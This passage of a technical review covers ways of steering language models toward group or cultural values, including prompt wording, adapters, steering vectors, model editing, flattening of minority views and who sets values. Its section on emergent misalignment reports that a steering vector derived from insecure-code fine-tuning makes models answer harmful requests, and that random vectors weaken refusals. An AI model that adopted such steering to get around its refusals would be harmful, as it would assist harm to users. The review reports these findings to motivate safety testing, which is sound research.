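A developer can also weaken an adapter by multiplying $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1. Since training fits the adapter at full strength, half strength won't necessarily produce half the shift, so the developer has to measure each setting's effect.

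### When the wording changes the persona

Without a strength setting, a developer who wants a different result from a prompt has to change its wording, which can have effects of its own. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this systematically. They reviewed prompts from 47 papers and identified nine common types, which combine three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating who the person is:

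- The prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or present an interview in which the person has already stated their identity.
- It can describe the person in ordinary words, add category labels such as "gender", or give only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

The study tested two phrasings of each type on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and short biographies for 15 American groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender, and answered 100 survey questions for eight of those groups.

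Prompts that used an interview format or names produced fewer of the words that distinguish a group's self-descriptions from those of white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. The wording of the prompt could even change the language of the response. OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when prompts of the "Think of a Hispanic woman" type described the person in ordinary words, but it wrote all of them in English with the interview format.

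Wording mattered less for survey answers. OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to human opinion, had an average Wasserstein distance from human answers of 0.14 with most prompt types, including interviews that gave only a name, and 0.12 with interviews that stated the person's identity. The evidence for using names is therefore stronger on stereotyping than on opinions.

No wording fixed the two models that did worst, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which were further from people's answers than random answers would have been. Llama gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, although it often identified the majority's view correctly. The interview format is a sensible starting point, but developers still need to test each model with several wordings. Lutz and colleagues used only English prompts and studied only race and gender, so the results may differ for other groups.

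### Effects on unrelated behaviour

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two small Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their replies. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how well they addressed the user's request, and how fluent they were. The table shows the changes from the unadjusted 2-billion-parameter model.

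| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The fine-tuning row covers only 13 concepts, while the others cover 50. Yang and colleagues also measured side effects on mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and responses to harmful requests. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt written by a language model also had larger side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

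The averaged vector had worse side effects when users wrote in languages other than English. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, it produced the concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The prompt written by a language model reduced relevance by 0.20 and barely affected fluency. A developer who builds a vector from English dilemmas for use with Korean speakers could therefore miss much of this loss by testing only in English. The concepts tested were general, so the results may not carry over fully to moral values.

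When a model is steered towards one moral value, some change in its other values may be desirable. In Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, related values such as tradition and conformity sit next to each other on a circle, and conflicting values sit opposite. *Steering Geometry* (2026) proposes a test based on this theory, in which steering towards one of 20 values should improve accuracy on its neighbours and reduce it on its opposites. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering between concern for individuals and concern for the group. Where this changed a model's moral answers, it also shifted the model's answers about Schwartz's values and political ideology in the directions psychologists would expect.

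Such shifts suggest that the vector's effect extends beyond the wording of one questionnaire. But they are a problem for a developer who wants a model to give more weight to family duty without changing its answers to political questions. Survey answers from the group can show which combinations of values its members hold.

Decoding and adapters also have side effects. For example, models followed instructions less well with ARGS, and their sycophancy changed after training on a group's opinions.

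### Editing one moral judgement

Model editing is meant to be more specific than ordinary training because it changes one association at a time. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested it in *CounterMoral* with 1,200 edits covering care ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each edit aimed to replace a conventional judgement with an unusual one, such as changing the completion of "cheating on an exam illustrates" from "dishonesty" to "creativity".

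One study compared three editing methods with two kinds of training on GPT2-XL. ROME changes the weights of one layer. SERAC leaves the model unchanged and sends relevant prompts to a second model. IKE puts examples of the new judgement in the prompt, so it is an inference-time method. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Linking verb reworded |
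|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

LoRA did best overall because its edits usually still worked after rewording. ROME often failed when "cheating on an exam" became "committing academic dishonesty", probably because it ties the edit to the original phrase. *CounterMoral* calls its fine-tuning baseline full fine-tuning, but that baseline changed only one preset layer, so its low scores are weak evidence about training a whole model.

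All five methods seemed to leave judgements of other actions almost unchanged, with an average change in probability below 0.003. This could partly be because the tested words were unlikely both before and after the edit, and Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of unrelated judgements was limited. Training on many examples can have wider effects, such as the drop in factual test scores after NormAd training. GPT2-XL is also very old, and GPT-4 generated the edits, so the edits don't represent any group's views.

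### When a narrow vector has broad effects

The most serious failure of specificity is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that a steering vector can have the same effect. They made the vector by fine-tuning models on insecure code and averaging the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then added it to the original models.

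The original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. The fine-tuned version gave coherent harmful answers to 20% of them, and the original model with the vector did so for 23%. On a second set of 300 requests, the rates were 0%, 29% and 35%. The vector also increased harmful answers in the five other models tested.

In a separate test of different steering strengths, the rate of harmful answers rose to 37% and then fell to zero at the strongest setting, where only four of the 313 replies were coherent. A developer who counted only harmful answers could mistake incoherent text for safe behaviour.

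These results don't show that vectors for cultural values cause broad misalignment. Dang and colleagues built theirs from opposed answers to everyday dilemmas, not from a model trained to cause harm. When Cao and colleagues used their method to build a vector from secure code, it produced no harmful answers on either set of requests. They conclude that the effect depends strongly on how the vector is built, and that arbitrary vectors don't necessarily cause it.

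The risk is more plausible if a developer extracts a vector from a model trained on a group's unfiltered posts, some of which endorse violence. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals, so it makes sense to test any cultural vector on harmful requests before using it. Adapters need the same test, because the model fine-tuned on secure code gave coherent harmful answers to 10% and 15% of requests in the two sets, although steering with the vector extracted from it produced none.

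### Combining several values

A group's outlook involves several values, and a model prompted to express them all may not give each its intended weight. In the *VALUEFLOW* experiments, a strongly requested value could dominate the others.

Few-shot comparative regression avoids asking the model to balance the values itself. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use the model to score possible responses, and a simple rule then makes the choice:

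1. For each attribute, such as loyalty or liberty, give the model a definition, five similar examples with known scores, and all the possible responses.
2. Have the model write a reason and a score for each response. Save the scores, which run from 0 to 1 after rescaling.
3. Choose the response whose scores $s_k$ are nearest to the target $t_k$, as measured by $\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - t_k)^2}$.

Suppose response A tells the daughter to stay with her mother and scores 0.8 for loyalty and 0.2 for liberty. Response B tells her to take the job and visit often, and scores 0.4 and 0.5. For a target of (0.5, 0.5), A's distance is 0.42 and B's is 0.10, so the rule selects B. For a target of (0.9, 0.1), the distances are 0.14 and 0.64, so it selects A. The second choice needs no new model call because the scores haven't changed.

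Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions with six attributes and on ordinary requests with five, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The table shows how often each method picked the response nearest to the target, according to human annotators' scores. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
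| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary requests | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary requests | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The advantage is consistent, but accuracy on moral questions is still low. Adding examples to the competing prompt did not clearly help, so examples alone don't explain the advantage. The prompt also did badly when the target scores were low, because the models tended to choose high-scoring responses.

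Saved scores make it practical to serve many targets because the same scores work for all 117,649 combinations of seven levels across six moral attributes. However, the first choice takes longer than with an ordinary prompt, and the method can only choose among the responses it receives. If the model's interpretation of loyalty differs from a group's, the error affects every target that includes loyalty.

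With rewards, a developer can combine values by changing their weights, although opposed rewards can cancel out. Steering directions are harder to combine. Che and Wu place ten values on a shared axis and use their positions to calculate a direction for a pair of values without examples of that pair. Moving between the two ends of the scale changed the balance between the values by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions trained on the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. The balance shifted as intended for all eight pairs, though only slightly for honesty and wellbeing. But because the pairs share nearly the same axis, a developer can't easily use this method to favour privacy over autonomy without also changing the balance between honesty and helpfulness.

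Adding two adapters together is simple arithmetic, but adapters trained separately may not work well together. CuMA reduces this problem by training its adapters jointly.

### Ending and undoing a change

A developer who uses an inference-time method can return to the base model for the next conversation, but stopping the method partway through a conversation can leave some of its effects in place.

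| Method | How the developer ends the change | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Remove the instruction | Earlier replies in the conversation |
| Decoding | Stop applying the reward | Earlier replies in the conversation |
| Steering vector | Stop adding the vector | Earlier replies and stored activations |
| Separate adapter | Unload the adapter | Earlier replies and stored activations |
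| Merged adapter | Subtract it or reload the base model | Small rounding errors after subtraction |

In the experiments with insecure code, Cao and colleagues added the vector only while the model read the prompt and wrote the next three tokens, yet it affected replies that could run to hundreds of tokens. To remove a group setting completely, a developer should therefore start a new conversation and clear any stored activations.

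### Who holds the controls

A model's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it may want different settings. The developer controls the weights and decides whether others can access the logits or activations. A deploying organisation, such as a hospital, usually writes the system prompt and may choose an adapter. Users can state their values in a message, but can change other settings only if the service lets them.

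A system prompt doesn't give the deploying organisation complete control. In one example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the system prompt required the reply to begin with "Hello", the user asked for "Greetings", and the model began with "Greetings". Steering the model towards the system's instructions can strengthen the organisation's control, but at a high strength one reply passed an automatic check even though its meaning was distorted. A hospital that sets a respectful tone towards elders would have to test whether the model keeps that tone when a user asks for blunt advice.

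Comparative regression makes it easier to divide control among several parties because the target is separate from the model. For example, a developer can supply the scoring model, a hospital can allow loyalty targets between 0.3 and 0.8, and a patient can choose a value within that range. The software can enforce these limits without relying on the model to interpret conflicting instructions.

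## How can each approach misrepresent the group?

A developer can control a method precisely and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 65% of a group's members think the daughter should take the job abroad and 35% think she should stay with her mother. A model that answers for them can make four errors.

| Error | Example | Common source |
|---|---|---|
| Misportrayal: giving outsiders' view of the group | The answer describes strict families that members wouldn't recognise | Training text written about the group by other people |
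| Exaggeration: overstating how far groups differ | The model answers "stay" 90% of the time | A one-line label, or steering that is too strong |
| Flattening: losing disagreement within the group | The model always answers "go" | Training on the most common answer, or always choosing the highest reward |
| Essentialism: treating identity as the cause of an opinion | The answer is "stay, because that is who we are" | A prompt or adapter that represents a person only by their group |

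### Answers that resemble an outsider's

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is an early test of misportrayal, using four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. It covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers instructed the models to speak from the perspective of the same identity, then used six similarity measures to test whether the models' free-text answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

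When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures) for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the count was 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The tendency to resemble outsiders' imitations didn't appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

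Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, and when a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider. Naming a group in a prompt can therefore lead the model to draw on what other people have written about it. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of group members, though not for every model. But a name doesn't show that someone is blind or non-binary, so this remedy can't help two of the groups that the models portrayed worst.

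Dao-Sy and colleagues cite *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (2026), by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, as evidence that models stereotype the moral values of non-Western countries.

Judgements from real members address the source of the problem more directly. Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models trained in the usual way on online text, and exclude those trained on text linked to its authors' identities. Fine-tuning on members' own answers provides such a link, as does including them in a prompt. But other language models generated much of the training data in this field, including the conversations set in a Suzhou teahouse and the answers about Moroccan norms. Training an adapter on such data can build an outsider's view into its weights.

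### Why a larger panel doesn't remove a stereotype

A persona panel reduces errors that differ from one persona to the next, but not errors that all the personas share. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that treating the personas' errors as independent is a simplification, because the same language model answers for every persona. If all the personas also share an error $b$, perhaps from a stereotype of the country, the expected squared error of their average is

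$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the independent errors and $N$ the number of personas. If $b$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 1, the error is 1.64 with one persona, 0.89 with four and 0.65 with a hundred. It can never fall below 0.64, however many personas the developer adds.

To test how much DISCA depends on describing the right country, Dao-Sy and colleagues also replaced the country's profile with that of a random country or of the country most different from it. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average misalignment score (MIS) by only 0.001 to 0.003, from about 0.356. On Qwen2.5-14B, it rose by about 0.02, from 0.395. At least for the smaller model, most of DISCA's improvement therefore depends little on which country the prompts describe. A better score can come from answers that are less extreme overall, so it doesn't prove that a panel represents a particular country.

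### Differences between the wrong groups

Personas can exaggerate the differences between groups, as GPT-4o's political personas did, but understating them may be more common. Da Silva and colleagues compared how much groups defined by traits such as country, age and employment differed in models' answers and in people's. In 52 tests of unadjusted models, the differences were too small in 43 and too large in nine, all of which concerned religious attendance or social trust.

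Only one of those nine tests showed even a weak match (a correlation above 0.1) between which groups differed most in the model's answers and which differed most in people's. A developer can't fix this by weakening the persona or steering vector. A model that wrongly shows old and young people disagreeing and men and women agreeing would still show that pattern if every difference were halved.

Errors of this kind can be invisible in a total. For groups that don't overlap and together make up the population, the total share choosing an answer is the weighted sum of the groups' shares. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $h_g$ the share of its members who choose the answer and $m_g$ the model's figure, the total is exactly right whenever

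$$\sum_g w_g\,(m_g - h_g) = 0$$

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size are at 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two figures. Its errors of −60 and +60 percentage points cancel out in the population average. When the groups differ in size, the smaller one can have the larger error. For example, if one group makes up 70% of the population, an error of +15 points for that group cancels an error of −35 points for the other.

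Checking the average error within groups helps, but it can also miss important differences. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups on a scale from 0 to 10. All three invented models below reproduce the population's overall distribution exactly.

| | Mean of group A | Mean of group B | Mean of group C | Accuracy | Variation | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | | | |
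| Model with no differences | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model that exaggerates | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Model that swaps B and C | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The accuracy scores can't distinguish the models, but the scores for variation and structure show what is wrong with each. Although these cases are constructed, the near-zero structure scores of real models suggest the problem isn't only theoretical.

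### How training removes a minority

Training only on a group's most common answer teaches the model to leave out every other view, even one that most members of a large subgroup hold. Suppose 60% of a country's people are young and 80% of them choose "go", while 40% are old and only 30% of them do. Nationally, 60% choose "go", so every training example has "go" as its answer. The model then learns to give old people an answer that 70% of them reject.

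da Silva and colleagues' separate adapters for Germany and Mexico learned from one typical answer per question. Training lowered the median score for variation between groups from 0.75 to 0.50 within Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 within Mexico. The structure score hardly changed. This is direct evidence that per-group fine-tuning can flatten the group it is meant to represent.

*Aligned but Flattened* examined flattening in models trained on individual people's answers instead of one typical answer. The researchers trained one version of each of six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They tested each trained model on 31 questions, using descriptions of 80 other people per country that included age, education and social class.

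Their diversity score compares a model's answers for people from different countries:

$$D = \text{average of } 1 - S(y_i, y_j)$$

$S$ is the similarity between two answers. On an ordered question with four options, the first and third have a similarity of $1 - 2/3$, or 0.33. On an unordered question, $S$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The table lists $D$ multiplied by 100, how often the models chose people's most common answer, and how many different options the models used.

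| Model | Diversity, before and after | Most common answer, before and after | Options used, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
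| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Training brought every model's answers closer to those of the people described, but it made the answers much more alike. The fine-tuned models sometimes settled on a minority view. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all of them chose "do not trust very much" every time, while 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". The researchers suggest the models defaulted to an answer close to most people's. But always answering "trust somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on the paper's own measure, so this explanation is incomplete.

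The test probably overstates how much disagreement the models lost. The researchers always took the most likely answer, so a model that gave "go" a probability of 65% for everyone would look as uniform as one that gave it 100%. Some disagreement could therefore survive in the probabilities. Even an ideal model would probably score below 37.9 on this test, because two people with the same description can disagree, but the model gives the same answer for both. These limits don't explain the fall in diversity, since the researchers tested the original models in the same way.

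The study also trained one model for all 14 countries, and its diversity score compares people in different countries. Separate adapters might preserve more of the differences between countries, but they wouldn't necessarily preserve disagreement within each country, as the German and Mexican results show.

*Aligned but Flattened* also reports mixed evidence of harm to the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, the match improved in three models and worsened in three, with the largest fall in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, the match worsened in all six models. Training can therefore improve the average match across countries while worsening it for people whom the model already represented badly. Similarly, training in the sycophancy study helped some American groups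 more than others.

### Whether better targets prevent flattening

Models without fine-tuning also understate the variety within groups. Wang and colleagues found that all four models' answers varied less than group members' answers on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. The researchers also tried raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely throughout the text but adds no information about where members disagree. At a temperature of 1.4, the text became nonsensical but still varied less than people's answers on three of four measures.

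Training on the full distribution of answers supplies that information. da Silva and colleagues compared several training targets on Qwen3-VL-2B. The table gives the median ratio of between-group variation in the model's answers to between-group variation in people's answers. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a lower ratio means the model understates the differences between groups.

| Training target | Variation compared with people |
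|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.56 |
| Germany's typical answers | 0.13 |
| Mexico's typical answers | 0.31 |
| Full distributions from 46 countries | 0.55 |
| Full distributions from 22 American groups | 0.26 |

Training on full country distributions avoided most of the damage caused by training on typical answers, but it didn't restore the missing variation. The comparison also favoured it, because the training data included two of the four test questions for most of the countries tested. Training on American distributions was at a disadvantage, because the test covered groups in five countries. Its low ratio shows that knowledge about American groups may not transfer to other countries, but doesn't show whether such training works for Americans.

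*Aligned but Flattened* offers a more pessimistic explanation, that flattening probably occurs because fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the model. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the internal units that were highly active before training were highly active afterwards. The paper says its analysis isn't a rigorous test of causation. If fine-tuning always had this effect, the choice of training target would matter little, but it mattered a great deal for Qwen3-VL-2B. That result from one small model doesn't settle the question, but it gives developers a reason to try full distributions before giving up on fine-tuning.

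Best-of-n selection can also remove the minority's view, so inference-time methods need suitable targets too. A developer who wants to reproduce a group's distribution of views has to select answers in proportion to how common each view is in the group.

### When a panel overrules one of its personas

DISCA tries to limit flattening by penalising changes that a persona would object to. It measures persona $i$'s gain as

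$$g_i = |\delta_0 - \delta_i| - |\delta - \delta_i|$$

where $\delta_0$ is the model's default logit gap, $\delta_i$ the persona's gap and $\delta$ the proposed gap. Suppose the default is 0, three personas have gaps of 1 and the fourth has a gap of −1. Their average is 0.5. Moving there gives each of the first three a gain of 0.5 and the fourth a loss of 0.5. DISCA then searches near the average for a better compromise, and counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

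This discourages harm to a persona but doesn't forbid it. Dao-Sy and colleagues report that, by DISCA's internal measure, at least one of the four personas was worse off in 51.4% of scenarios on Qwen2.5-7B and 53.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. The protective adjustment is also small, typically 1% or less of the average persona's gap.

These percentages describe personas, which are summaries of survey data played by a language model. A persona's answer may be wrong about the people it stands for, so the percentages aren't rates of harm to real people. They also don't show how large each loss was. Whenever the default lies between the personas' answers, any change moves the result further from at least one of them, so a high figure partly reflects ordinary disagreement among the personas. The diagnostic does show that consulting a persona doesn't ensure that the result will reflect its view.

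Dao-Sy and colleagues propose an explicit limit on how badly the worst-off persona can do. But in the example, a strict limit would block every change and leave the model at its default of 0, which none of the personas chose. Where the task allows it, reporting both views would represent the panel better than any single compromise.

### When identity becomes the reason

Because a prompt such as "answer as a Japanese woman" singles out nationality and gender, the model may connect every opinion to them, even when the person's job, experience or relationship with her mother would explain more. Wang and colleagues found a crude example of this in GPT-4's style. When asked to comment on a friend's post, it opened with phrases such as "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

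A developer who only wants a wide range of answers may not need identity labels. Wang and colleagues compared demographic prompts with prompts based on political leaning, personality type, astrological sign or a short invented biography. On questions such as the possible harms of an app for renting personalities, no model needed demographic labels to reach its widest range, and the invented biographies usually did best. Prompts without demographic labels could help with Overton pluralism, although developers would still need to check the generated views against views that people hold. They don't help a developer who has to represent a particular group.

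Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a reference population, without assuming that the group has a single viewpoint. A developer can use the label "over 65" to check whether the model's answers match those of older people, then use the reasons those people give to write the prompt.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that even a detailed persona misses how identity works. A person has several identities, and the situation determines which one is active. A nurse might defend a patient's right to refuse care at work, then put family duty first when the patient is her mother. Harry and Feng represent behaviour as

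$$Y = f(\tau, I, X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ stands for stable traits, $I$ for the identity that the situation makes active, $X$ for the situation itself and $\varepsilon$ for noise. An ordinary persona prompt fixes $\tau$ and leaves the model to guess $I$. They prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce how a particular person responds to a situation beyond what is typical of similar people. By the same reasoning, an adapter selected only by nationality can't do so either.

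This result matters more for predicting how the same people judge a series of different cases than for estimating how a country splits on one question. People in the Re3Culture study gave more weight to conformity on questions of law than on personal choices, so moral preferences seem to depend on context.

Harry and Feng make a stronger case against fixed personas than for their alternative, which first selects an active identity and then asks the model to act from it. On Reddit data, this method came closer than fixed personas to the way real people vary between situations. On a survey about advertisements for clinical trials, it reproduced the overall effect of trust in healthcare, but not the survey's main finding, that the best advertisement depends on how much a person trusts the healthcare system. None of the methods they tested, including their own, captured much that was specific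 to individuals.

### When few members have answered

Using members' own judgements becomes difficult when the group is small. Partial pooling combines the group's few answers with those of similar groups:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\hat{p} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share among the $n$ members who answered, $\bar{p}$ is the share in similar groups, and $k$ sets how much those groups count. If 40% of 20 members choose "go", compared with 65% in similar groups, and $k$ is 30, the estimate is 55%. With 300 members and the same shares, it is 42%, because the group's own answers carry more weight.

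Pooling makes the estimate less noisy by pulling it towards other groups. If the small community really is unusual, pooling understates the difference. A developer can choose $k$ by taking small samples from well-surveyed groups and checking which value best predicts the remaining answers. That test is only informative if the small community resembles those groups.

Members can also review the model's answers. Adapting the design of Wang and colleagues' experiment, they could compare the model's reasons with reasons written by members and by outsiders. This could catch the odd remark about pictures of the border, which a multiple-choice score would miss. It can't show how common a view is, since a reviewer may recognise the view as genuine without knowing whether 10% or 60% of the group holds it. Reviewers from one faction may also reject a view that other members hold, so the review needs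 people who disagree with each other.

When neither surveys nor members can support an answer, the model can abstain from speaking for the group. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement in a panel of personas as a reason to abstain or to pass the decision to a person. But they also found that disagreement among the personas doesn't indicate where the base model is wrong. Four personas that share a stereotype will agree, and the system will answer with confidence. It would be safer to base the rule on human evidence, for example by requiring a minimum number of members' answers on similar questions before the model speaks for the group.

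## Who sets a group's values, and how can the setting be manipulated?

Answers from enough members can show what a group thinks, but not who has the right to decide what a model says on the group's behalf. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making a model follow chosen values from the normative problem of choosing them. Collecting ratings from thousands of people addresses only the technical problem, because someone has already decided whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

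Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, and found that the papers often failed to define whose judgements counted and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats the choice of who decides as a question of legitimacy, meaning what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority.

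### Five claims to authority

The case for following a survey majority is that it counts ordinary members, including those with no power in their community, and outsiders can check the count. Steingrüber and Baum also consider an argument from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person independently has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But members of one culture learn their views from each other, so their judgements aren't independent. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is a problem for anyone who follows the majority because nobody can prove what the daughter should do. And a majority may support a harmful norm. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models towards country averages, warns that culturally representative behaviour may conflict with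 what is morally desirable.

Community leaders can explain the reasons behind a norm and object when a company gets it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiculturalism notes that they may also exaggerate how much their members agree, because apparent unity strengthens their case with outsiders. The members most at risk include religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children. The entry describes the philosopher Will Kymlicka's distinction between external protections, which limit what outsiders can do to a group, and internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members can do. Letting leaders stop a company from training on sacred texts would be an external protection, while letting them make the model tell every daughter to stay at home would be an internal restriction. Feminist critics reply that external protections can lead to internal restrictions,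 since power over a group's own affairs can include power to keep discriminatory rules. A community panel therefore needs women and dissenters with a real say, and leaders shouldn't choose all its members.

Some decisions need one rule for everyone, and a democratic state can make such rules through elections, courts and published laws. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives a shared safety policy as an example and relies on democratic procedures to make such a rule legitimate. But a government can also use its authority to silence critics, and a state's borders may divide a community or contain several. A government's claim to set a group's values is strongest for rules that protect people from harm and weakest when it wants a model to present the official view as the population's opinion.

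A company controls its model's weights and has to answer for what its product does. It can also consult experts in ethics and act before a public process finishes. But its users didn't elect it, and it may profit from keeping them engaged. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality at a very broad level. No company can avoid that role entirely, because, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, even pluralistic methods define which perspectives are acceptable.

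In a private decision, the user has the best claim to set the values. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend following a user's own stated preferences when they are available, and never inferring a person's values from nationality. If 65% of a country would tell the daughter to go, a system that assumes every user there agrees is wrong about 35% of them, and those users may never learn that it guessed. But user control leaves out the mother, who has an interest in the advice but is not in the conversation, and one user's opinion is not evidence of what the group thinks.

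These claims are strongest for different decisions, which is a reason to divide the authority. The user could set the values for personal advice, members' answers could determine how the model describes the group, and a public process could set limits for everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a negotiation, because a model limited to the preferences that all people share would have almost none to follow.

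Steingrüber and Baum also lean towards hybrids in which, for example, affected people could supply the relevant reasons and experts could add missing ones or veto some. They think the most promising argument for giving affected people a say is that it prevents illegitimate coercion, but the argument works only if a model's values can coerce its users. That is hard to show when users can easily switch models, and easier when a single company's model handles their benefit claims or medical questions.

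### Where influence enters

Whoever has formal authority, other people can shape the result at several points.

| Decision | Inference-time methods | Per-group fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Developers can read and replace examples in a prompt | Thousands of examples merge into weights that nobody can read |
| Who defines the groups | A new label takes one sentence | A new group needs data and a training run |
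| Who sets the weights between views | An operator can change them for each query | They shape the training data and stay until retraining |
| Who selects the setting | Software can pick a prompt for each user | Software can pick an adapter for each user |
| Who sees the result | Users rarely see the system prompt | Users rarely know which adapter is active |

An operator can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but an auditor can read it. An adapter takes more work to change, and an auditor can't tell from its weights which views went into it. Reward models and steering vectors are as hard to read as adapters, so not all inference-time methods are transparent.

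Some inference-time methods also let one user's questions affect later users' answers. DISCA's running average for each country, for example, makes its results depend on which questions came before and in what order. Someone who sent many one-sided dilemmas might therefore shift later answers without changing the personas. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest estimating the average once, from a separate set of questions, which would prevent this.

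The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of people. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It simulated an attack that added votes only in the language where the favoured model ranked highest, up to about 10% of the votes in the dataset. The added votes were copies of real ones, so the attack needed no false preferences. A developer could similarly make a group's adapter look faithful by testing it mostly on questions where the group already agrees with the base model.

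Offering a version for each country can also mislead users. In *PLURAL*, DPO training brought models closer to their target countries, but the adapted models remained much more alike than the countries' profiles are. Someone who selects their country's version may still get much of the base model's outlook.

### When a group exaggerates its view

Suppose three groups must share one setting, from 0 to 1, for how much weight a model gives to family duty. The first group wants 0.2, the second 0.4 and the third 0.6. If everyone reports honestly and the developer takes the average, the setting is 0.4. The third group can instead claim 1.0, which raises the average to 0.53, closer to the 0.6 it wants. If the first group responds by claiming 0 and the second by claiming 0.2, the average returns to 0.4, but every report is now false and the developer no longer knows what any group wants.

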